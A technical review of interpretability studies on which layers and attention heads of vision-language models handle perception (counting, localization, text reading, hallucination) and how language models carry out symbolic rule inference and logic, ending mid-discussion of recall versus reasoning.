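Bi and colleagues' *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* is the broadest survey of where vision-language models attend to images, covering every attention head in nine models. All nine belong to the LLaVA line, but their language models come from four families (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 and Phi-3) and have 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. The first layers attend heavily to the image. However, experiments that cut or swap image information indicate that much of the visual processing happens in the middle layers, and that reading text happens later still.

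### How attention to the image changes with depth

Bi and colleagues used PointQA, a set of counting questions whose answer is a single digit from 1 to 7. Some questions named the object ("How many people are in the picture?"), while others asked only about "objects" or "beings". Some images had a box drawn around the relevant region. For 5,700 examples, the researchers measured how much each head attended to the image when the model produced the digit.

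Attention to the image was high in the first layers, dipped, rose again in intermediate layers and then tapered off, although a few heads in the last layers attended to the image again. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 followed this pattern, but the smallest model, built on Phi-3, was most active in its middle and late layers. Drawing a box on the image changed little, while naming the object in the question activated additional heads, including one as deep as layer 30.

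Models from the same family mostly had the same visual heads. The correlation between their head scores, which combined attention weight and concentration, was above 0.8. Between families it was below 0.1, so a list of visual heads from one family can't be used for another.

Attention weight alone gave inconsistent results across benchmarks. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the image, and on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers. To find out why, Bi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to show what word the model would predict at that depth. On these benchmarks the leading answer settled within a few layers, but on the counting questions it kept changing until near the end. They argue that counting requires the model to "look twice",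 first to identify the object and then to search the whole image for it. When they added concentration as a second measure, the heads' behaviour was more consistent across datasets.

They also removed heads from each third of the network. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 85.3% on POPE, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
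| 20 highest-scoring visual heads | 28.2 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| 20 random heads | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

This looks like strong support for early perception, but the score itself favours low layers. With S as a head's visual attention share, c as its concentration (here higher means more focused) and l as its layer number, the formula is

$$\text{Score} = S\,\bigl(1 + c\, f(l)\bigr), \qquad f(l) = \frac{k}{l+\epsilon} + a e^{-bl}$$

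The bonus f(l) is largest at layer 0, so it tilts the first group towards the very first layers, where any damage passes through the whole network. The bonus alone cannot explain the difference between thirds, because each third supplied 20 heads. Results from removing more heads suggest that the damage from removing early heads was not specifically visual. POPE accuracy fell to about 16% without the 50 highest-scoring early heads, and to about 11% without 100 of the *other* early heads. Guessing on yes/no questions would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers.

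### Why a high visual attention share can mislead

A PointQA prompt has about 650 tokens, of which 576 come from the image. A head that spread its attention evenly would therefore have a visual attention share of 0.89 without favouring any token. Bi and colleagues found that first-layer attention in their 7-billion-parameter model was broad, so part of the early peak may reflect the number of image tokens.

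The peak does not appear in every model either. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, found high attention to the image in layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5-7B but not in Shikra or MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4 gives its language model only 32 image tokens, which fits the explanation based on the number of image tokens.

Visual attention sinks are another complication. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, use this name for image tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever word the model is processing, yet contribute little. These tokens have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of the residual stream, the same ones that are extreme in the first token of the input, the usual sink in text models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. With D as the length of the vector x, the test is

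$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \,\in\, \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m} x_m^2}} \;\geq\; 20$$

A token is a sink if one of these values is at least 20 times the typical size of the vector's entries. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance barely changed, but blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks also added much less to the residual stream than other image tokens did. About 90% of the sinks lay in the background, but 83% of all image tokens did too, so location alone does not identify them.

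Kang and colleagues correct for sinks by calculating the fraction of a head's image attention that goes to non-sink tokens. For a head that puts 0.60 of its total attention on the image, including 0.45 on sinks, this fraction is (0.60 − 0.45)/0.60 = 0.25. Heads with a high fraction tended to attend to the objects mentioned in the text. Blocking those heads from attending to the image hurt POPE performance more than blocking random heads.

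In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sinks appear at layer 2 of 32 and persist through the last layer. They can inflate the visual attention share at almost any depth but do not explain the peak in the first two layers. *SAGE* (2026) describes a related pattern in which early and final layers attend to nearly the same image regions for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers depends on the question in the prompt.

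*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) concludes that sinks passed on from the vision encoder play a crucial role, so not all sinks are disposable. Because Kang and colleagues define sinks by a property of the language model, the two studies may be describing partly different tokens.

### Cutting the path from image to text

Attention knockout tests whether a model uses the connection between two groups of tokens. The researcher sets the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied this to the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024). They used six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and kept only the questions that the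 model answered correctly.

Stopping question tokens from reading the image lowered the probability of the correct answer at two depths. Around layers 0–4, the probability fell by about 60% on average, which would take it from 0.90 to 0.36. Around layer 10, it fell by about 21% for four of the question types, and less for questions that compared objects or combined conditions.

Blocking the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the first drop, and blocking the objects themselves caused most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first transfers general information about the image to the question tokens and later adds details of the relevant objects. In the middle layers, this information then moves from the question tokens to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the image had little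 effect. The answer became readable with the logit lens only around the middle of the network, much later than Bi and colleagues found on POPE and MMBench.

This is the best causal evidence for early perception, though the depths are approximate because each test blocked a window of nine layers. A test centred on layer 4, for example, also blocked layers 5–8. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B also showed less early flow from patches outside the relevant objects.

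Image descriptions also depend on the prompt's tokens reading the image. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), captioning failed completely when they could not. When only the newly generated tokens were cut off from the image, the model could still name some objects, with an F1 score of 0.4 (F1 combines how many objects it names with how many of those are right). *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) measures how much of the information that predicts the answer is available only from the visual side. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this part declined with depth, while the part available only from the language side rose sharply in late layers.

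### Middle layers and objects that are not there

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. To look for its origin in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Jiang and colleagues had the model caption 2,000 photographs, then compared attention at 4,397 mentions of real objects with attention at 1,842 mentions of hallucinated ones.

They divide the layers with sustained attention to the image into two stages. In layers 5–18 of 32, the word being generated collects visual information, but the logit lens cannot yet turn image tokens into fitting words. In layers 19–26 it can, so a patch showing a bus yields a word related to buses. When the model hallucinated an object, its heads attended less to the image in layers 5–18 and tended to attend to different objects from one another.

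Attention summed over the middle layers (5–18) ranked a real object above a hallucinated one about 74% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on the attention values, it did so 89.6% of the time using layers 0–4 and 90.2% using layers 5–18, so detecting hallucinations is not specific to the middle layers.

An intervention shows the differences between layer depths more clearly. Jiang and colleagues raised the attention scores of image tokens during captioning and tried this in four ranges of layers. They raised the scores most where many heads already had strong scores.

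| Layers changed, of 32 | Captions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of all objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 10.4% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 15.7% |

Layers 5–18 gave the best result, but that range has 14 layers and the earliest range has only five, so the earliest range may matter just as much per layer. The benefit dropped sharply after layer 18, where increasing attention to the image hardly helped.

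### A few heads that find objects

The group that described visual sinks also found what they call localization heads (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*). Given a phrase that describes an object, these heads usually attend to the matching part of the image. But for "third banana from the right", one such head attended to both the third and the fourth banana, and the paper's method failed to pick out the right one.

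To find them, the researchers first kept heads with a visual attention share above a threshold, 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then looked for attention that formed a compact patch. They marked every image token with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marks into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \ln P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the fraction of marked tokens in cluster i. Twelve marked tokens in one cluster give H = 0, while three clusters of four give H = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Over 1,000 examples, they counted how often each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy.

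In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two best heads for locating objects were both in layer 14 of 32. Adding the attention maps of three heads and drawing a box around the result located the right object 86.5% of the time on a standard test, compared with 87.0% for Shikra, a model of similar size trained to output boxes. The method worked in ten models, and using five heads instead of three usually made it worse.

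In the same study, visual attention share alone was a poor way to choose heads that locate objects. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads chosen by both share and entropy located 87.2% of objects, compared with 23.9% for three chosen by share alone and 31.3% for three chosen by entropy alone.

However, Kang and colleagues left the first two layers out of the search, so their results cannot rule out useful heads there. They also built the boxes themselves from the attention maps, so their results show that an outside observer can find the object using three heads, but not that the model relies on only those three.

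*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a causal test in which researchers erased an object from a photograph with an image-editing model, then measured how much putting back each head's activation from the original image restored the answer. The influential heads were mostly in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and 16–22 in InternVL, another open model. These ranges were the same for locating the object and for classifying it, so the two tasks did not rely on heads at separate depths.

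### Recognition, counting and reading text

Seeing involves several tasks that do not all depend on the same layers. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects or the word displayed. While the model answered a question about one image, they replaced that image's tokens at a single layer with the other image's tokens and checked whether the answer changed. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

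Recognising whether an object was present depended most on layers 0–10, though almost every layer had some influence. The effect on counting peaked around layer 12, where 87% of answers changed. The effect on locating an object peaked at layer 18 (100%), and the effect on reading a word peaked at layer 22 (93%).

Shi and colleagues also tested ordinary benchmarks by removing the image tokens from all layers after a certain depth:

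| Layers with image tokens | Object presence (POPE) | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Reading text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**: all 32 | 86.4 | 56.2 | 47.2 |
| First 24 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| First 16 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| First 12 | 83.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 |
| First 8 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 9.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B**: all 28 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| First 24 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| First 20 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 15.3 |
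| First 16 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 13.8 |

LLaVA hardly needs the image after layer 16 to tell whether an object is present, but having it in only eight layers is not enough. Qwen needs the image for longer, and can barely read text if it is removed after layer 20. Some benchmarks are poor tests of vision. On ScienceQA, LLaVA lost only 3 of its 69 points when image tokens were present in just eight layers.

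In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied counting in the same Qwen model with 100 pairs of images of black dots. They replaced the activations of chosen tokens with those from an image with a different number of dots and checked whether the model gave the other image's count. It usually did when they replaced the image tokens' activations before layer 15. From layer 15, the image tokens' influence fell sharply while the last prompt token's influence rose, peaking at layer 23. The correct number became the logit lens's top prediction only in layers 27 and 28.

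Replacing all the image tokens at layer 1 is almost the same as showing the model a different picture, so a strong effect before layer 15 does not mean that early layers do the counting. The informative result is that the count leaves the image tokens at layers 15–22. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found the same two stages in Qwen2.5-VL models fine-tuned for counting. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) is less informative about depth, because its patches at layers 12 to 19 replaced the activations of all tokens at once. After such a swap, the remaining layers process the other image's data, whichever layer is patched.

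The route from image to answer also differs between Qwen and LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues found that image information in LLaVA reached the answer through the question tokens. In Qwen, replacing the question tokens had almost no effect on counting, so the count seems to pass directly from the image to the end of the prompt.

Shi and colleagues found a peak at layer 12, before this handover. The difference may be due to the images or to how the two studies defined an effect. Shi and colleagues treated any change in the predicted number as an effect, including one that only disrupted the count, while Che and colleagues required the prediction to change to the other image's number. Shi and colleagues' own estimate of the depth is also imprecise, since they give layers 14–16 as the counting layers elsewhere.

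Che and colleagues then patched single heads and found that 43 of 784 mattered for counting. Those that attended strongly to the image and produced number words were mainly in layers 18–24. Others, deeper in the network, also produced number words but attended little to the image, apparently collecting a count that earlier heads had produced. Heads whose output matched colours and shapes were most common in layer 1. The researchers identified this last group from attention and decoded words, so the evidence that the model needs them is weaker.

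Deep layers also retrieve details from the image. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that when a model describes an object in a scene, the object's position appears in intermediate layers and its features in later ones. This suggests that the model first identifies the object's position and then uses it to retrieve the features.

Vision-language models may not have separate attention heads for reading text in images. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) proposed a class of heads for this task, distinct from those that copy words from a written prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the two groups overlap in both Qwen2-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL. Training a model specifically to transcribe images left most of the same heads in use but changed how strongly each one contributed.

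### What the vision encoder has already done

Che and colleagues point out that on simple synthetic images, a linear probe can recover the number of objects with over 99% accuracy before the language model does any processing. A probe that finds the count in an early layer may therefore be detecting information that the vision encoder had already extracted.

The language model does use this information. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on images of black stones, which the model counted perfectly within its training range. The paper found the number of stones in the encoder's output and showed, by hiding the tokens of individual stones, that the answer depends on those tokens.

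Most vision-language models take their image tokens from a fixed layer of the encoder, and the choice of layer affects what information the language model receives. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) trained LLaVA-style models on different encoder layers and found that deep layers were essential for reading text, while shallow and middle layers were better for counting and locating objects. Some differences between visual tasks therefore arise in the encoder, before the language model processes the image.

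The language model's first layers seem to add little to the image tokens. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), letting image tokens skip the first six layers preserved or slightly improved performance on general questions. This is compatible with the early transfer that Zhang and colleagues found, because a layer can copy information from image tokens to the question without refining the image tokens.

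Text tokens depend far more than image tokens on being processed layer by layer. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) moved activations from earlier to later layers in Qwen2-VL-2B. Doing this in the vision encoder raised the correct answer's logit slightly, by about 0.65. Moving text activations from language layers 2–12 into the last three layers lowered it by about 14 and destroyed the output.

### How early is "early"?

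Dividing each layer number by the model's total number of layers puts the causal results on a common scale. Some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer between studies is not meaningful.

| Visual step | Model | Layers | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image information reaches the question | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0–4 of 40 | 0–10% |
| Details of relevant objects reach the question | LLaVA-1.5-13B | around 10 of 40 | 25% |
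| Extra attention to the image reduces hallucination most | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 of 32 | 16–56% |
| Recognising an object | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mainly 0–10 of 28 | 0–36% |
| Counting, by swapping image tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | around 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Count moves from image to prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15–22 of 28 | 54–79% |
| Locating an object | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Reading text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 of 28 | 79% |

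In LLaVA, general image information is transferred in the early layers. It is also roughly true that models recognise the presence of an object early. But in Qwen2.5-VL, counting, locating objects and reading text depend on image tokens in the middle or later part of the network. The early layers mostly pass on what the image encoder has already extracted.

The claim that later layers do the reasoning is better supported, since the deepest counting heads in Qwen work on information already in the text stream. But there is no single depth at which the model stops taking information from the image. A rule that looked for perception heads only in early layers would miss the heads in layers 18–24 of 28 that carry the count from the image into the text stream. If the rule also relied on a high visual attention share, it would favour the layers where that share is least informative.

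## Are symbolic operations carried out by deeper heads?

In the case researchers have studied most closely, symbolic operations are mostly not carried out by deeper heads. When a language model infers an abstract pattern from examples, heads in its early layers turn words into variables, and heads in its late layers turn a variable back into a particular word. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) traced this sequence in Llama-3.1 70B, a text-only model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They use "symbolic" strictly, to mean computing over abstract variables. Studies of logic problems and factual recall place some kinds of reasoning later in the network, but they measure other things, and their evidence for separate groups of heads is weaker.

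### A rule about meaningless words

Yang and colleagues gave the model two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe". The right answer here is "ks", because the examples follow the ABA rule, in which the third item repeats the first. Under the other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". The words are random tokens, so associations learned in training don't help, but the model still completed 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly. Psychologists had used rules of this kind with seven-month-old infants to argue that human thinking relies on symbols.

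Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", such a head compares the word with the two before it and attends to the one that matches. It then copies that word's place in the example instead of the word itself. The output therefore marks the third item as "same as the first", which is the variable A.
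2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third item of each example, find A both times, and predict that the missing item is also A.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, use A as a pointer. They look for the word that fills role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

The last stage works only if the model has recorded that "ks" fills role A. Yang and colleagues assume it has, because earlier research found that language models attach a kind of index, called a binding ID, to items that belong together.

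### Separating the variable from the word

A head that helps produce "ks" might carry the variable A or simply the word "ks". To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a head's output from one prompt into the run on another. They paired each prompt with two variants:

| Prompt | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ks ixe | ks |
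| Different rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac / yi ptest ptest / ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, last words swapped | iac ilege iac / ptest yi ptest / ixe ks | ixe |

The different-rule prompt has the same third items and the same answer as the original, but the words play different roles. For example, "Iac" at the end of the first example is an A in the original and a B in the variant. Copying a head's output from the variant into the original run should therefore change nothing if the head carries only words. If the head carries the variable, the model should instead predict B, which is "ixe" in the original prompt. The swapped prompt keeps the rule and changes only the word, so an effect there points to heads that carry the word.

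Patching from the different-rule prompt had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in intermediate layers. Patching from the swapped prompt had its effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. This is the order expected from the three stages. Individual heads' scores for the three roles were almost unrelated, so the stages use largely separate groups of heads.

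Yang and colleagues based these results on 200 prompts, up from 20 in the first version of their paper. In the later version, they also added a significance test that kept the chance of any false positive among all the heads below 5%.

Yang and colleagues then used representational similarity analysis to check what the heads' outputs contain. They worked out how similar the outputs should be across prompts if they encoded only variables, and how similar if they encoded only words. The actual similarities had these correlations with the two predictions:

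| Heads | Variables | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The retrieval heads are only partly symbolic. Their queries, which help determine which tokens they attend to, matched the variables (0.57) far better than the words (0.06). The heads take part in the symbolic operation by following a pointer, but what they write into the residual stream is closer to a concrete word.

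The variables are not fully abstract either. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the particular words, and in the first version Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three stages. They suggested that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form. In the later version they trained a linear probe to read the variable from the heads' outputs. It was right more than 98% of the time on prompts with entirely new words, so part of the output is the same whatever the words are.

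A further test suggests that the "variable" may be quite simple. Yang and colleagues tried rules with four items, such as AABA and ABCB, to find out what determines where the symbolic induction heads attend. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with an item's position within its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to look up what filled the same position in earlier examples. This meets the strict definition of a symbolic operation, since a position does not depend on the words in it, but it is a modest form of reasoning.

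### Whether the model needs these heads

Yang and colleagues also removed heads in order of their patching scores, using 40 new prompts (20 in the first version). For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In one control, they removed random heads from the whole model. In the other, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers as the original heads. Both controls required removing almost every head in the model to produce the same drop.

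The same-layer control rules out an effect of the layer alone, but it is lenient because it uses the heads least likely to matter. Random heads from that layer would have been a fairer comparison. The ablations also measured performance only on the rule task, so these heads, like those Huang removed from GPT-2 small, may matter for almost every task.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers had already described two kinds of mechanism that resemble symbolic induction. An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "ks ixe" appeared earlier and the model now reads "ks" again, the head makes "ixe" more likely. These heads matter for predicting literal sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with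 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences of made-up tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

An ordinary induction head can't solve the ABA problem, because "ks" and "ixe" never occurred before the last line. But some researchers had proposed that induction heads also do looser, more abstract matching. Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether their symbolic induction heads were the same heads. They gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that an induction head should find. This score correlated at only 0.11 with the symbolic induction score (0.13 in the paper's first version).

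The comparison with function vectors gave the opposite result. A function vector is a summary of a task, which certain heads produce after the model reads some examples. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples, then restore one head's usual output at the end of the prompt and measure how much the correct answer recovers. The heads that scored highly were mostly the symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86 (0.82 in the first version). When Yang and colleagues instead restored outputs at the third item of each example, the scores correlated with those of the symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but not the symbolic induction heads (0.06). They infer that the early heads summarise each example and the intermediate heads combine the summaries.

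Both correlations partly reflect how the scores were measured. The function-vector score and the symbolic induction score both come from replacing head outputs (patching) at the same position on the same task, so some agreement is expected. The induction-head score measures attention on a different task. Attention and patching often pick out different heads, so the correlation of 0.11 is weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than it looks.

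### The same order, but different heads

Yang and colleagues tested nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. With ten examples per prompt, all nine solved the rule task almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB.

The order also held for two harder tasks in Llama-3.1 70B. One used letter strings: if "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "w x y" become? The other used word pairs related as synonyms or antonyms. But the heads that did the work were not always the same, even within a task. Yang and colleagues compared each head's score under the two versions of every task:

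| Heads | ABA and ABB | Next letter and previous letter | Synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The negative value means that the heads most active for the synonym relation tended to be among the least active for antonyms. The scores of symbol abstraction heads never correlated above 0.20 between tasks. A method that amplifies "symbolic" heads would therefore need a different list of heads for each kind of problem, even though the stages come in the same order.

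The letter strings also show computation in deep layers. For "w x y", the retrieval heads fetch "y", but the answer is "z". The feedforward blocks had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, so the model apparently copies the letter first and then moves one step along the alphabet. This supports the idea that deeper layers transform information as well as retrieve it. However, the feedforward blocks carry out this transformation, so rescaling attention heads changes it only indirectly.

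### What happens when models learn the rule from scratch

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained new models on a shorter version of the task, with one example followed by two words. Their main model had the same design as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Patching at the third item of the example had its effect in the first layer, where three heads behaved like the symbol abstraction heads of larger models. The output of these heads depended on the rule and hardly at all on the words.

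The model did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Li and Webb conclude that it applied the rule by rotating part of the residual stream at the last position. Suppose that the stream there has two slots, one for the word in role A and one for the word in role B, and that the output layer reads the second slot. Under ABB, the right word is already in place. Under ABA, a quarter turn puts it there:

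$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{ks}\\ \text{ixe}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\text{ixe}\\ \text{ks}\end{pmatrix}$$

To see when this happens, Li and Webb trained a probe on each layer using prompts with one rule only. The probe had to say whether a given word was the answer. Under ABA, the answer is always the word in role A, so the probe could succeed by reading either the role or the answer. Tested on ABB prompts, where the word in role A is the wrong answer, it had to reveal which of the two it was reading:

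| Layer | Probe follows the role | Probe follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

In this model, the probe detects the abstract role in the early layers and the concrete answer in the late ones. Li and Webb inferred the rotation from these probes and from the paths that activations follow through the layers, but they did not test it by intervening on it.

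#### Why some models learn variables and others don't

Li and Webb also asked what makes a model learn the variables at all. They averaged the residual stream at the third item over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, giving $\hat e_{A,\ell}$ and $\hat e_{B,\ell}$ for each layer $\ell$. Then they swapped one average for the other while the model processed a new ABA prompt:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

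The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high rate means that the model represents the rule in the same way for different words and uses that representation. Li and Webb varied the training data and measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy:

| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
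| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always play one role | All words: near 0% | No words: 98% |

The last row is the most informative. Models trained on either kind of data answered ordinary test prompts almost perfectly, but those whose training words each had a fixed role could memorise which words were As and which were Bs. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, models with a 100-word vocabulary failed. The first row is less informative because models trained on 200 prompts never learned to handle new prompts. The comparison of rules is also confounded, because the ten rules were five items long and the two rules only three, so length changed along with diversity.

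With small vocabularies, the flip rate did rise if training continued long after the model had mastered the task. With 50 words, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise as accuracy did. In a much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, the flip rate was already 96% when accuracy reached the threshold, perhaps because the model had too little capacity to memorise the words. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, likewise found that a two-layer model can learn abstract templates.

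These results help explain why the original GPT-2 models lacked symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues had suggested that the mechanism might need a model or training set of a certain size. Li and Webb used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model and produced the heads by changing the training data, so model size can't be the obstacle for this simple task.

#### The same signature without attention

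Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might seem necessary for symbolic computation. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they made queries, keys and values identical, and when they gave each position its own feedforward weights. Replacing the dot product between queries and keys with a small network lowered the flip rate to about 90%. They also trained a plain feedforward network with no attention, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. The transformer mastered the task faster, in about 20,000 training steps compared with 40,000 for the feedforward network.

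A high flip rate therefore shows that a model has a representation of the rule that controls its answers, but not that attention heads computed it. How the feedforward network computes this representation is unknown. The evidence that heads compute it in transformers comes from patching the heads.

In a second task, the model read two names, each followed by an attribute, and then one of the names again, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to answer "tall". In training, the names and attributes were arbitrary tokens. As in the first task, the model computed an abstract index before retrieving the word. Two heads in the first layer identified whether the repeated name belonged to the first pair or the second, and heads in layers 2–6 of 12 then fetched the attribute.

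### Logic problems

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to what people usually call reasoning. A typical prompt was "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", and the correct answer was "True". They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on one- and two-step problems covering 11 rules of logic. They analysed only pairs of prompts that a model answered correctly both before and after a fact was changed.

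When the researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the final question in late layers. This order could have simply followed the order of the text, so they repeated the experiment with the expression before the facts. The facts still mattered earlier than the expression, which makes staged processing in these models more credible than results from a single prompt format would.

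The model kept using the facts after the early layers. Restoring a fact's correct value in late layers helped the model, and it helped more with harder problems (an average correlation of 0.45 between difficulty and the size of the effect). The model seems to go back to the premises when it can't reach the answer in one pass.

Chen and colleagues then sorted heads into three groups by where they attend. Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between parts of the prompt. Transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within one part and carry it to that part's last token. Fact-retrieval heads, in middle to late layers, attend from the question or expression back to the words "True" and "False".

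Removing the top heads of each group from Qwen3-14B lowered the model's preference for the right answer, measured as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. These are the changes when the facts came first in the prompt:

| Number of heads removed | Splitting | Transmission | Fact-retrieval | Random heads outside the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.09 | −0.34 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
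| 16 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.37 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.21 | −0.51 | −0.58 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.39 | −0.72 | −0.74 | +0.04 |

All three groups clearly matter more than the random heads. Chen and colleagues write that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads however many are removed, but by this measure the transmission heads mattered more when 8 or 16 heads were removed. The random heads could also come from any layer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a head's role from the effect of its depth.

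Removing different groups of heads had clearly different effects only in the two Qwen3 models. Llama's accuracy on these prompts started at 60% and fell to about 55% regardless of which group or how many heads the researchers removed. The model had probably started giving the same answer to nearly every problem. In Mistral, removing random heads also caused severe damage.

The deepest group again retrieves concrete tokens, here the words "True" and "False". Evaluating the expression, the step that most resembles a symbolic operation, depends on the middle layers. But the attention patterns show only how information moves, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether feedforward blocks carry out the Boolean operations.

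### Recall early, reasoning late?

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) state the opposite view most clearly in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They conclude that early and middle layers mainly recall facts, while deeper layers reason. Their recall questions were like "What is the capital of France?" The reasoning questions included puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which the model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. Others gave the model two facts to combine. For example, it was told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

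Fartale and colleagues compared activations at the last token of each prompt, then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that seemed specific to recall or reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered both by 2%. These results appear to show a double dissociation between recall and reasoning.

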